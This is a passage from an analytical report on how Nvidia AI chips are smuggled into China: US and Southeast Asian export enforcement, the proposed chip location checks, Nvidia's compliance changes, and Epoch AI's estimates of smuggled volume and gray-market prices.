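The letter cited public cases and presented no evidence from inside Nvidia. Huang's denial to the Senate on December 3 covered only customers that Nvidia believed were diverting chips, but the legal test for knowledge is broader. A salesperson who thought a customer was probably a front, but hoped it wasn't, could have met that test without believing the customer was diverting chips.

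### Declarations and customs

An exporter, or the freight company acting for it, files an electronic declaration that describes the goods and gives their value, recipient and any license. US customs officers and agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) use these declarations to decide which shipments to hold. In its *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS counted 705 detentions and 232 seizures of goods of every kind in fiscal year 2025.

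US customs officers can open very few boxes, so they depend on export declarations, which smugglers can falsify, as they allegedly did in Operation Gatekeeper. These officers also never see a server that a factory in Taiwan sends to Malaysia.

Burnham argues that the government should move its scrutiny "from the airport gate to the factory floor", with a law requiring sellers to check their customers more carefully before shipping anything. He adds that export law doesn't stop a Chinese company from buying chips inside the United States. His proposal has the advantage that Nvidia makes the first sale of nearly all its chips, wherever the server builder is. But it would give more work to the company employees whom smugglers already fool with forged papers.

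### Visits to the buyer

BIS's export control officers work at US embassies and consulates and visit foreign buyers to confirm that exported goods are where they should be. BIS had only about a dozen of these officers in 2024 and has requested 40 more, which would more than quadruple that number. In fiscal year 2025, the officers did about 88% of the 1,840 end-use checks that BIS completed in 73 countries. If there were still about a dozen officers, they averaged more than 130 checks each.

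Only 54 of the checks took place before shipment, when BIS can still stop the goods from leaving. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025, or roughly 560 for every pre-shipment check.

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General has criticized how BIS follows up its checks in China and Hong Kong. Its *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 checks for nearly 1.8 million exports in fiscal year 2024, or about one in 10,000. Most of those exports were ordinary goods, and BIS picks the ones that concern it, so the ratio makes the checking look worse than it is.

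The auditors' findings about the checks BIS had picked are harder to excuse. Of 642 checks it ordered between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open in its computer system, including 23 that officers had never carried out. The other 76 were waiting for staff to rate the results and close them, and half had waited more than a year. In 13 cases where the visit had gone badly or the officer couldn't complete it, BIS had not put the Chinese companies on its watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the system can't send reminders.

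The 23 missed checks covered goods worth only $1.75 million, about the price of six AI servers. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations. But completing more visits wouldn't solve every problem, because inspectors see only what is in a building on the day they visit. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with replicas for the inspectors.

### Penalties

BIS agents investigate violations, and BIS can impose civil fines itself. The Justice Department brings criminal cases, in which each defendant faces up to 20 years in prison. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, called penalties before the Trump administration "anemic". Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, and indictments rose from 112 to 162.

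Few of these results concern AI chips. Of the $108 million in civil penalties for 2025, $95 million came from Cadence Design Systems, which had supplied chip-design software and hardware to listed Chinese organizations. In February 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fined Applied Materials $252 million for exporting chipmaking equipment to another listed organization. The 65 convictions that BIS reported for fiscal year 2025 include those of people who sent guns to Mexico or aircraft parts to Venezuela.

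The 2025 penalties were larger than BIS's budget for the following year, but most of the civil total came from one settlement with an established American company, which had a business to protect and money to pay. A shell company set up to buy servers has neither, and although prosecutors can threaten its American owner with prison, they can seldom reach the customer in China who paid for the chips.

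In early November 2026 the Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force, whose work includes addressing foreign governments' misuse of AI. Meanwhile, the government has cut back on training and outreach to exporters, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), an analysis by the think tank CSIS. Smaller distributors may need that training to spot smugglers.

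### The law in Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan

Smugglers who move servers from Johor to Hong Kong break US law, but US agents have no power to search a warehouse in Johor. Malaysian police and customs officers can search it only if the shipment also breaks Malaysian law.

Malaysia doesn't require a license to import AI chips. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to send American ones out of the country, so anyone who ships them without one commits an offense there, regardless of US law. However, data centers don't have to tell the government who their customers are. According to Teoh, people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. The permits also do little to stop smugglers who mislabel the goods.

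Singapore's prosecutors rely on local offenses such as fraud, as in the $390 million server case. Fraud charges work when a buyer deceives a seller, but not when the two work together. On November 12, 2026, Singapore also complained that its investigators had received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in a 2025 investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed.

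Taiwanese companies build many of the world's AI servers, and Super Micro allegedly sent its diverted servers through its facilities in Taiwan. Taiwan has its own permit system for strategic high-tech goods. In June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, but a front company in Malaysia would not be on that list.

The US government has tried to make these laws stricter through trade agreements, several of which commit the other country to align its controls with American ones and cooperate on enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned in November 2026 that it might blacklist foreign companies and people involved in evasion, and downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate it.

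### Checking a chip's location by its reply time

Some members of Congress want the chips themselves to provide evidence of where they are. In the most discussed method, a server in a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ speed of light × reply time ÷ 2.

The division by 2 is there because the signal has to go out and come back. Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, and a server in nearby Singapore gets a reply from one of them after 10 milliseconds. Light covers 300 kilometers per millisecond, so

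distance ≤ 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometers.

Hainan, the large island off China's southern coast, is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and the mainland is farther, so the chip is not in either part of China. In practice, the signal travels mostly through optical fiber, where light is about a third slower, which means the chip is probably within 1,000 kilometers of Singapore.

A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. An 80-millisecond delay could come from a chip in Shanghai or from one in Johor on a busy network. Smugglers can delay a reply, but they can't make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. The test can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but it can't by itself show that someone smuggled a chip into the country.

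The test also requires each chip to sign its reply with a secret key stored in its circuits. Otherwise, a cheap computer in Johor could reply on behalf of a chip in Shanghai. Anyone who extracted the key could still do this. A chip that is switched off can't reply, and Huang told senators that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data center installs them. Finally, the test doesn't show who is using the chip, so a server in Johor would pass it while running a model for a customer in Beijing.

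### The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The bill would make the Commerce Department require, within a year of enactment, a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. The department would choose the mechanism, and could require timed signals or accept site inspections or written assurances from companies instead, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Written assurances alone would add little to the certificates that smugglers already forge.

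Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill's inspections are only "periodic". A company that knew the date could move the evidence, so inspectors would need to arrive at random or with very short notice. The Super Micro allegations support this objection, since the defendants allegedly had time to prepare their replicas.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. It is one of three chip bills that lawmakers may add to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

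The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could of course do the tracking. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, supports his account because it lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" companies outside the United States to use the software.

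Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. The new requirement should increase that number, but it leaves out buyers that aren't cloud companies, such as the front companies in most of the smuggling cases. A smuggler could also buy from a distributor and never install the software. A legal requirement that covered every exported chip would be harder to avoid, particularly if chips that stopped reporting no longer received software updates and repairs.

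Critics object to location checks on security grounds as well as feasibility. Any added way to communicate with a chip gives hackers something new to attack, and Nvidia argued in 2025 that building hidden access or off switches into chips would help them. Supporters reply that a location check requires neither hidden access nor an off switch. The chip only has to sign a short message, and data center chips already have keys for proving to customers that nobody has tampered with their software. This answers most of the security objection, as long as Congress doesn't later add a way to disable chips remotely.

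The objection about trust is harder to answer, because it depends on what customers believe. China's internet regulator cited American proposals for location tracking when it questioned Nvidia about the H20, and a government in the Gulf or Southeast Asia might also dislike having its data centers check in with a server that Americans control. Supporters of location checks say that buyers have few good alternatives to American chips, and that many already must disclose where their chips are to get a license. Some would probably accept a location check if it let them buy without waiting for a license.

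### Nvidia's change of position

In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and Nvidia dismissed some smuggling reports as "tall tales". His claim was doubtful even then, because Singapore had already charged three men over servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said the diversion happened among the customers of Nvidia's customers' customers.

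Two days earlier, in nearly 12 hours of questioning by House members, he had mostly answered that he did not know or did not recall, CBS News reported in *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026).

He has a fair point that Nvidia doesn't choose every buyer of a Dell or Supermicro server. But he also lacked information about those buyers in 2025, so he shouldn't have been so sure then that nobody was diverting chips.

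Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked in June 2026, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, whether the indictments had led Nvidia's board to review how the company checks its customers. In November, Nvidia announced several changes:

- A new board committee oversees national security and export controls. It has three members, with Suzanne Nora Johnson as chair, and will hire outside experts.
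- A chief compliance officer will oversee compliance across the company, including export controls. Nvidia had not yet filled the post on November 30.
- A vice president of global intelligence leads a new national security team, whose staff have worked in government.
- The chief security officer now reports directly to the chief executive.

When Nvidia created the committee on November 17, Colette Kress was interim chief executive, and the trade compliance team was to report to both her and the committee. Huang then returned as chief executive. Nvidia originally meant the chief compliance officer to report to a board committee, but the officer will now report to both Huang and the board (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*). An officer who wants to stop a large sale may therefore have to overrule the executive responsible for the company's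 revenue.

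## How many chips were smuggled, and at what price

By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, according to the most detailed public estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That figure is a median, and the true number could be less than half or more than twice that. Any estimate of the trade has to rely on indictments, news reports and dealers' claims.

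Epoch AI made two separate estimates of chip smuggling, one based on chips leaving the lawful supply chain outside China and the other on chips sold to buyers inside, and combined the results. It counted only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rented abroad.

### Counting the missing chips

The first method starts with a list of twelve allegations from 2024 and 2025 about diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI left out attempts that it knew had failed. The list adds up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and needs two corrections. Some allegations are false or exaggerated, so Epoch AI assumed that about 80% of the total was accurate. Investigators and reporters also miss many schemes, so it assumed that they had found about 25% of the diverted chips. By hand:

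282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's own median for this method is much lower, about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The main reason is that two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the list, and Epoch AI discounted each of them individually:

- **Super Micro (141,000 H100-equivalents).** Prosecutors allege that most of the servers Company-1 ordered went to China. Epoch AI assumed that the diverted share was between half and all of the $2.5 billion.
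- **Megaspeed (111,000).** Epoch AI assumed that somewhere between none and all of the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count had gone to China.

Taking the middle of each range leaves about 106,000 for Super Micro and 55,000 for Megaspeed. The other ten cases add about 30,000:

191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000.

Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation instead of taking the middle of each range. The simulation draws a random value for every uncertain number, calculates the total and repeats this many times. Epoch AI also allowed for doubt about each of the smaller cases, which probably explains part of the remaining difference.

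The result depends heavily on how many chips Megaspeed sent to China. The hand calculation gives about 435,000 if it sent none and about 790,000 if it sent all 50,000.

The evidence for the smaller entries varies in quality. Epoch AI's count of 1,776 H100s for Hao Global, the Texas company, is one of the better-supported figures because it comes from a plea deal. Two other entries, worth $140 million and $250 million, add up to the $390 million in Singapore's fraud case, and those servers may have stayed in Malaysia. These two entries account for about half of the H100-equivalents outside the two largest cases.

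### How much do investigators miss?

The 25% detection rate is the weakest number in the calculation. Epoch AI gives its range as 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note, with a median of about 25% in both. In the hand calculation, a rate of 10% gives about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 60% gives 255,000 and 80% gives 190,000. The inconsistency therefore affects only the low end of the estimate, but varying the rate within either range can change the estimate several-fold.

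Epoch AI chose its detection rate partly by comparing chip smuggling with tax evasion, for which it cites 25% detection, and corporate fraud, for which it cites 33%. It expected investigators to find a larger share of smuggled chips than of some other illicit goods, because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. The comparison with tax evasion is loose, because a tax authority can audit people at random to estimate how much it usually misses, while nobody has audited a random sample of AI servers in Southeast Asia.

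A single rate also ignores the size of a scheme. Finding a quarter of the chips means missing three for every one found. If the missing chips were in large schemes, there would have to be several more operations like Super Micro's that nobody has noticed. That seems unlikely, because buyers on this scale stand out, as Company-1 and Megaspeed did. Small schemes are much easier to miss. Suppose investigators found half of the chips in the two large cases' category but only a tenth of the rest:

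161,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 + 30,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 500,000.

This is close to Epoch AI's median for the method, but it describes a different trade, in which nearly half of the chips move in small lots.

The list may also be incomplete. Prosecutors brought the Super Micro case only in March 2026, months after the last sales, and other cases may still be under seal. Gregory Allen told a House committee in *Written Testimony* that by mid-2024, journalists at The Information had interviewed people in eight separate H100 smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Epoch AI's list includes only three individual dealers with orders that large.

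### Counting the dealers

Dealers in China sell restricted chips fairly openly on a gray market. The chips left lawful supply chains, but Chinese law doesn't forbid selling them. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising online and spoke to 25 of them. A month later The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11 of them.

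Epoch AI's second method multiplies the number of dealers by what each one sells. It builds on a model from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, whose own results appear in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle of these ranges, in proportional terms, is about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips:

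75 × 1,600 = 120,000 chips.

Some Chinese buyers set up their own shell companies instead of buying from gray-market dealers. Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, and dividing by 0.82 to include the rest raises the total to about 146,000 chips. The simulation should give a higher number because a few very large dealers raise the average well above what a typical dealer sells.

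For 2025 it widened the range to between 20 and 200 dealers because reporters had published fewer counts. It also raised the upper limit on each dealer's sales to a rate of 40,000 chips a year for the months when BIS had stopped H20 sales. Over both years, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The largest dealer in the 2024 range sells about 60 times as much as the smallest, so the total calculated from it is very uncertain. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among sellers that gave quantities, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips each. Together, the listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers have reason to exaggerate their stock, and several may advertise the same servers.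 If ten brokers offered the same 1,200 chips, adding up their listings would give 12,000.

### Combining the two methods

Epoch AI combined the methods by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to the one based on diversions because more of its evidence comes from specific cases. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined median is closer to the dealer method's 700,000 than to the diversion method's 530,000, even though the diversion method has more weight. Both methods produce some extremely high totals, and when the two are averaged, those totals raise more of the combined results. Averaging also narrows the interval, so its low end is higher than either method's.

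The two methods share much of their evidence, so they don't justify that narrowing as independent methods would. Five of the twelve allegations on the diversion list also appear on the resale list, and some of the servers that dealers sold in spring 2025 may be ones that Super Micro's staff allegedly diverted. Epoch AI is almost certain that the true total is above 300,000. That seems a little too confident, since its diversion method alone allows for 180,000.

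### Three estimates that are partly one

The two other main public estimates are lower, but well within Epoch AI's range. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, the only year it covered. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, added an estimate for 2025. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the medians, with 90% intervals in parentheses.

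| | CNAS (2024) or ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
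| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1,300,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch AI's count of smuggled chips is 24% to 30% higher than CNAS's in each year, but its total in H100-equivalents is about 54% higher because it assumed that the chips were faster. For 2024, it assumed that 83% were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% for CNAS, and that most of the rest were A100s, which are about a third as fast as an H100. For 2025, it assumed that about half were B200s or B300s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

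This change in the mix of chips matters more than the growth in the number smuggled. According to Epoch AI's figures, smugglers moved about two-thirds more chips in 2025 than in 2024, but three times as much computing power.

On these assumptions, ChinaTalk's two-year total is slightly too high. ChinaTalk counted CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, though a third of them were probably A100s. Using the table's figure of 103,000 instead would lower the total from 452,000 to about 415,000.

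Agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS, and all three relied on the same few newspaper investigations.

### Checks from customs and repair shops

Customs records provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers had less reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs, since owning and selling them is legal in China. At Megaspeed's average import price of about $34,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 94,000 chips, a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled in those two years.

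The gap may have causes other than smuggling. Two countries often record the same trade differently, especially when goods only pass through one of them, and some of the servers may have held no restricted chips. But the comparison also leaves out chips that smugglers sent through other countries or declared as something else. It supports an estimate of tens of thousands of chips smuggled through Malaysia, but doesn't establish the worldwide total.

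China's repair shops are another sign of scale. About a dozen small firms were fixing advanced Nvidia chips by July 2025, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. Two of them said they mostly fixed H100s, which Nvidia could not lawfully sell in China. One could handle 500 chips a month and the other 200. At rates between these two, twelve firms would repair about 29,000 to 72,000 chips a year. Industry sources said a chip usually lasts two to five years before it needs repair, which would imply between 60,000 and 360,000 chips in use. This is only a rough check, because the other firms may be much smaller and some of the chips are A100s that entered China legally. Still, this much repair work would be hard to explain if China had only a few thousand H100s.

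Quartz reported in 2025 that Chinese companies intended to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips at about three dozen data centers in the country's western deserts. The companies evidently expected to get the chips, but the plans don't show that they had them.

### What the November 2026 disclosures change

As of late November 2026, Epoch AI had not revised its April estimate. By then BIS had blacklisted Megaspeed, and a Blackwell rack from a shipment to Malaysia had turned up in Shanghai.

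A single indictment, in the Super Micro case, led ChinaTalk to raise its median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

The Megaspeed evidence should have a smaller effect because Epoch AI had already counted about half of the missing chips. Stronger suspicion of Megaspeed would raise Epoch AI's diversion estimate somewhat, toward the 790,000 in the hand calculation, but it shouldn't reach that figure, since nobody has traced the Shanghai equipment to the company. The $300 million California case from October raises the known total but doesn't automatically raise the estimate of the whole trade, because Epoch AI had already assumed that most smuggling was undiscovered and expected investigators to find some of it later. Adding each new case to the known total and still dividing by 0.25 would assume that each one implies three times as much additional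 smuggling that hasn't been discovered.

None of these estimates covers chips that smugglers brought in during 2026.

### Prices in 2024 and 2025

For three large H100 orders, Epoch AI gives the resale price and, for two of them, the manufacturer's price as well. Divided by the number of chips, they come to:

| Dealer, as named in news reports | H100s | Manufacturer's price per chip | Resale price per chip | Markup |
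|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie Zhou | About 2,000 | $25,000 | $51,500 | 106% |
| "Mike" | 4,800 | $37,500 | $47,900 | 28% |
| "William" | 2,400 | Not given | $50,000 | Unknown |

The resale prices are all close to $50,000, so the two markups differ mainly because the manufacturer's prices differ. Epoch AI puts the usual resale price at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's, so in 2024 a Chinese company with enough money could get H100s for perhaps 50% to 100% more than a buyer elsewhere paid. The trade was profitable for the sellers, who CNAS estimated probably made about $140 million on three reported deals.

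Renting a chip inside China could be cheaper than renting one in the United States, according to a 2024 Financial Times report cited in GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. The low rents suggest that chips were not desperately scarce, but they don't show that smuggled chips were cheap, because Chinese data centers had many older chips that they had bought lawfully.

The Financial Times found a much larger market the following year. It reported that more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China within about three months after BIS stopped H20 sales in April 2025 (BNN Bloomberg, *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs*, 2025). The newspaper used sales contracts, company filings and people who knew about the deals. It estimated the total from the contracts (Export Compliance Daily, *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled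 to China Earlier This Year*, 2025), and Reuters could not verify the findings (The Standard, *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*).

The B200, then Nvidia's newest chip, was the most popular. Distributors began selling it in May to companies that supplied data centers for Chinese AI developers. One seller, Gate of the Era in Anhui province, handled almost $400 million of the sales. It charged about 50% more than US prices, according to Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China*. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. Even if dealers had sold that much every quarter, the 2025 total would have been 176,000 H100-equivalents, just over a third of Epoch AI's estimate for the year. The rest of the estimate depends on sales that the newspaper did not report.

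A server with eight B200s cost more than 3 million yuan, or about $420,000, in July 2025, traders told Reuters. That is about $21,000 per H100-equivalent, less than half of what the H100 buyers had paid in 2024, so Blackwell chips had made gray-market compute cheaper despite the markup. Demand for them may have eased briefly that month, when the US government promised to allow H20 sales again.

### The price surge of 2026

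Gray-market chips became far more expensive in 2026. The main evidence is a series of price quotes for a server with eight B300s, a chip slightly newer than the B200. The last column assumes a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s.

| Date | Price in China | Per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Nearly $1 million | About $50,000 |
| September 2026 | $2 million | $100,000 |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | $140,000 |
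| Late November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | $150,000 to $170,000 |

The April price comes from Semafor, which reported that some server prices had doubled after a crackdown on smuggling dried up supply, so they had started near $500,000, close to the US price. The early November figure comes from Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, and is for a "rack", though the price fits the eight-chip servers in the other reports. Shalev (2026), in *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen*, cites the September and late November prices from a Washington Post investigation.

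Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Post that the same server sold for $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) puts the Chinese price at five to six times the US price. The worldwide shortage of AI chips can't explain most of this gap, because US buyers paid much less at the same time.

Prices for older chips also rose. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that servers with A100s, a model from 2020, had tripled in price by June and cost as much as $82,000. James attributes the increase to a customs freeze as well as the crackdown. Buyers were also using gaming cards. Companies that could get Blackwell servers easily would have had little reason to bid up such old machines.

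Prices surged partly because the United States made chips harder to get, but Chinese customs officers did too, and demand from Chinese developers kept growing. Limits on renting abroad probably also contributed, because a company that can no longer rent servers in Johor may try to buy some in Shenzhen. It is hard to say how much each cause contributed, because nobody has measured how many servers are still being sold. These are also asking prices, so a dealer who wants $3.4 million may accept less or may not have a server to sell.

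After the remote access rule took effect, sellers outside China began offering thousands of B300s, an unusually large number, including some meant for data centers that rented to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report relayed in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, said the rule had caused the surge. Rental prices in Asia dipped, and Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

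Smuggling becomes more profitable as the gap between chip prices inside and outside China widens. A smuggler who bought a B300 server for $550,000 and sold it for $3.2 million would gain $2.65 million before paying for transport, middlemen and bribes. On the 2024 Zhou order, the difference was about $210,000 for every eight chips. Enforcement may have cut the number of servers that get through, but it has also made each one that does worth about twelve times as much to smugglers. That gives them more money to spend on forged leases and fake servers, and a reason to try again after a shipment fails.

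The dealers in Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics market, were still easy to find. One told the Post that Russians and Iranians had been buying from him for four or five years. A high price limits how many chips a buyer can afford, but a military laboratory that needs only one server can probably pay it.

### Costs beyond the price

Smuggled chips have real disadvantages. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* reported that Nvidia offers no service or support for smuggled systems and calls diversion "a losing proposition across the board". Nvidia has an interest in saying so, however, and buyers who pay five times the US price evidently think the chips are worth it.

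The lost warranty is the easiest drawback to put a price on. Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces faulty chips for free for about three years. In China, one of the repair firms that spoke to Reuters charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) to fix a chip, and another charged about 10% of the chip's original price. The first firm's fee is 3% to 6% of the $50,000 that buyers paid for an H100 in 2024, and even several repairs would cost less than the markup.

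However, a repair shop can't always replace what Nvidia would. It can change a fan, fix a circuit board or diagnose faulty memory, and the first firm had a room for 256 servers where it tested repairs under realistic conditions. But if a chip is beyond repair, the owner has to buy a replacement on the gray market at the current price. Independent engineers also have less experience with Blackwell systems than with H100s, and ChinaTalk considers it unclear how well they can keep a large cluster running without Nvidia.

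Smuggled chips now reach China sooner after their release. Allen testified that large-scale H100 smuggling seems to have begun only after October 2023, about a year after the chip's release. The B200 reached Chinese dealers in May 2025, only a few months after Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips in quantity. But buyers still can't rely on a delivery date, because a seller may hold an order for a compliance review or customs may stop it. If the chips are late, an AI developer that has reserved a building and electricity for a particular month has to pay for them while they go unused.

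Building a large, uniform cluster is harder still. Traders told The New York Times in 2024 that customers often ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*. At 250 chips an order, a cluster of 10,000 would take 40 orders, perhaps from different dealers selling different chips. Chips training the same model have to wait for the slowest. If 900 H100s and 100 A100s split the work equally, all 1,000 would run at about the speed of the A100s, a third of the H100s' speed. Engineers can give the slower chips less work, but this takes time and rarely recovers all the lost speed. The company also needs matching network equipment, which may be restricted too.

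Larger orders solve the problem of mixed chips but attract attention. According to a news report that Epoch AI quotes, William's order of 2,400 H100s was so big that Nvidia sent staff to the site to make sure the expensive equipment was properly installed. The order still went ahead.

Some developers may have built large clusters anyway. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek had developed a new model with thousands of smuggled chips, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Smugglers reportedly took the chips out of data centers abroad in dismantled servers and brought them into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called it "far-fetched". If the report is right, DeepSeek had to have the servers rebuilt without the manufacturer's help, but it got enough suitable chips to train a leading model.

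## How much the controls limited Chinese computing power

Chinese companies get computing power from legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips rented in other countries. In the spring of 2026, Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk estimated the total from all four sources at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, just over half of it smuggled or rented. Judging how much the controls limited China's computing power also requires an estimate of what Chinese companies would have had without them, which nobody can observe.

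### Four sources of compute

| Source | Period | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 2020–2025 | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese chips | Mostly 2024–2025 | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | Mostly 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | Early 2026 | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

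Zakaria is most confident in the estimate of lawful imports, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. H20s make up nearly half of these imports. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s for almost $18 billion, which Epoch AI also converts to about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Most of the rest are A100s, A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold before BIS restricted each model.

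Measured by raw speed, the H20 cost about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, when gray-market dealers were charging about $50,000 for an actual H100. But many buyers wanted H20s for running models, and the table understates how good they are at that.

Huawei's chips account for more than three-quarters of the Chinese computing power in the table, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the faster 910Cs. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, came second with 470,000 much slower chips, together equivalent to about 70,000 H100s. The computing power figures are based on rated speeds, which Zakaria warns the chips may not reach in use.

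Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would raise the total to about 3 million. Data from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* equates 1.9 gigawatts at OpenAI with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million, which is twice Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling but within its range. SemiAnalysis may also be counting chips that arrived in 2026.

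Rented compute is both the largest source and the least certain. Zakaria started from the known and reported clusters, the most important being ByteDance's in Johor, and then multiplied to account for unreported ones. He asked the four large American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese customers, and none would tell him. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of 9 million. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that, before BIS restricted remote access, the Institute for Progress expected about 1 million at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later.

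Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino approached the total from the other direction, by asking how much compute China's AI services need. In the demand-side estimate for ChinaTalk, he reckoned that chatbots, business customers, recommendation systems and the like keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Deployed chips are idle almost half the time, so this takes about 431,000 installed. Another 128,000 for training brings the minimum to roughly 558,000. He then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment:

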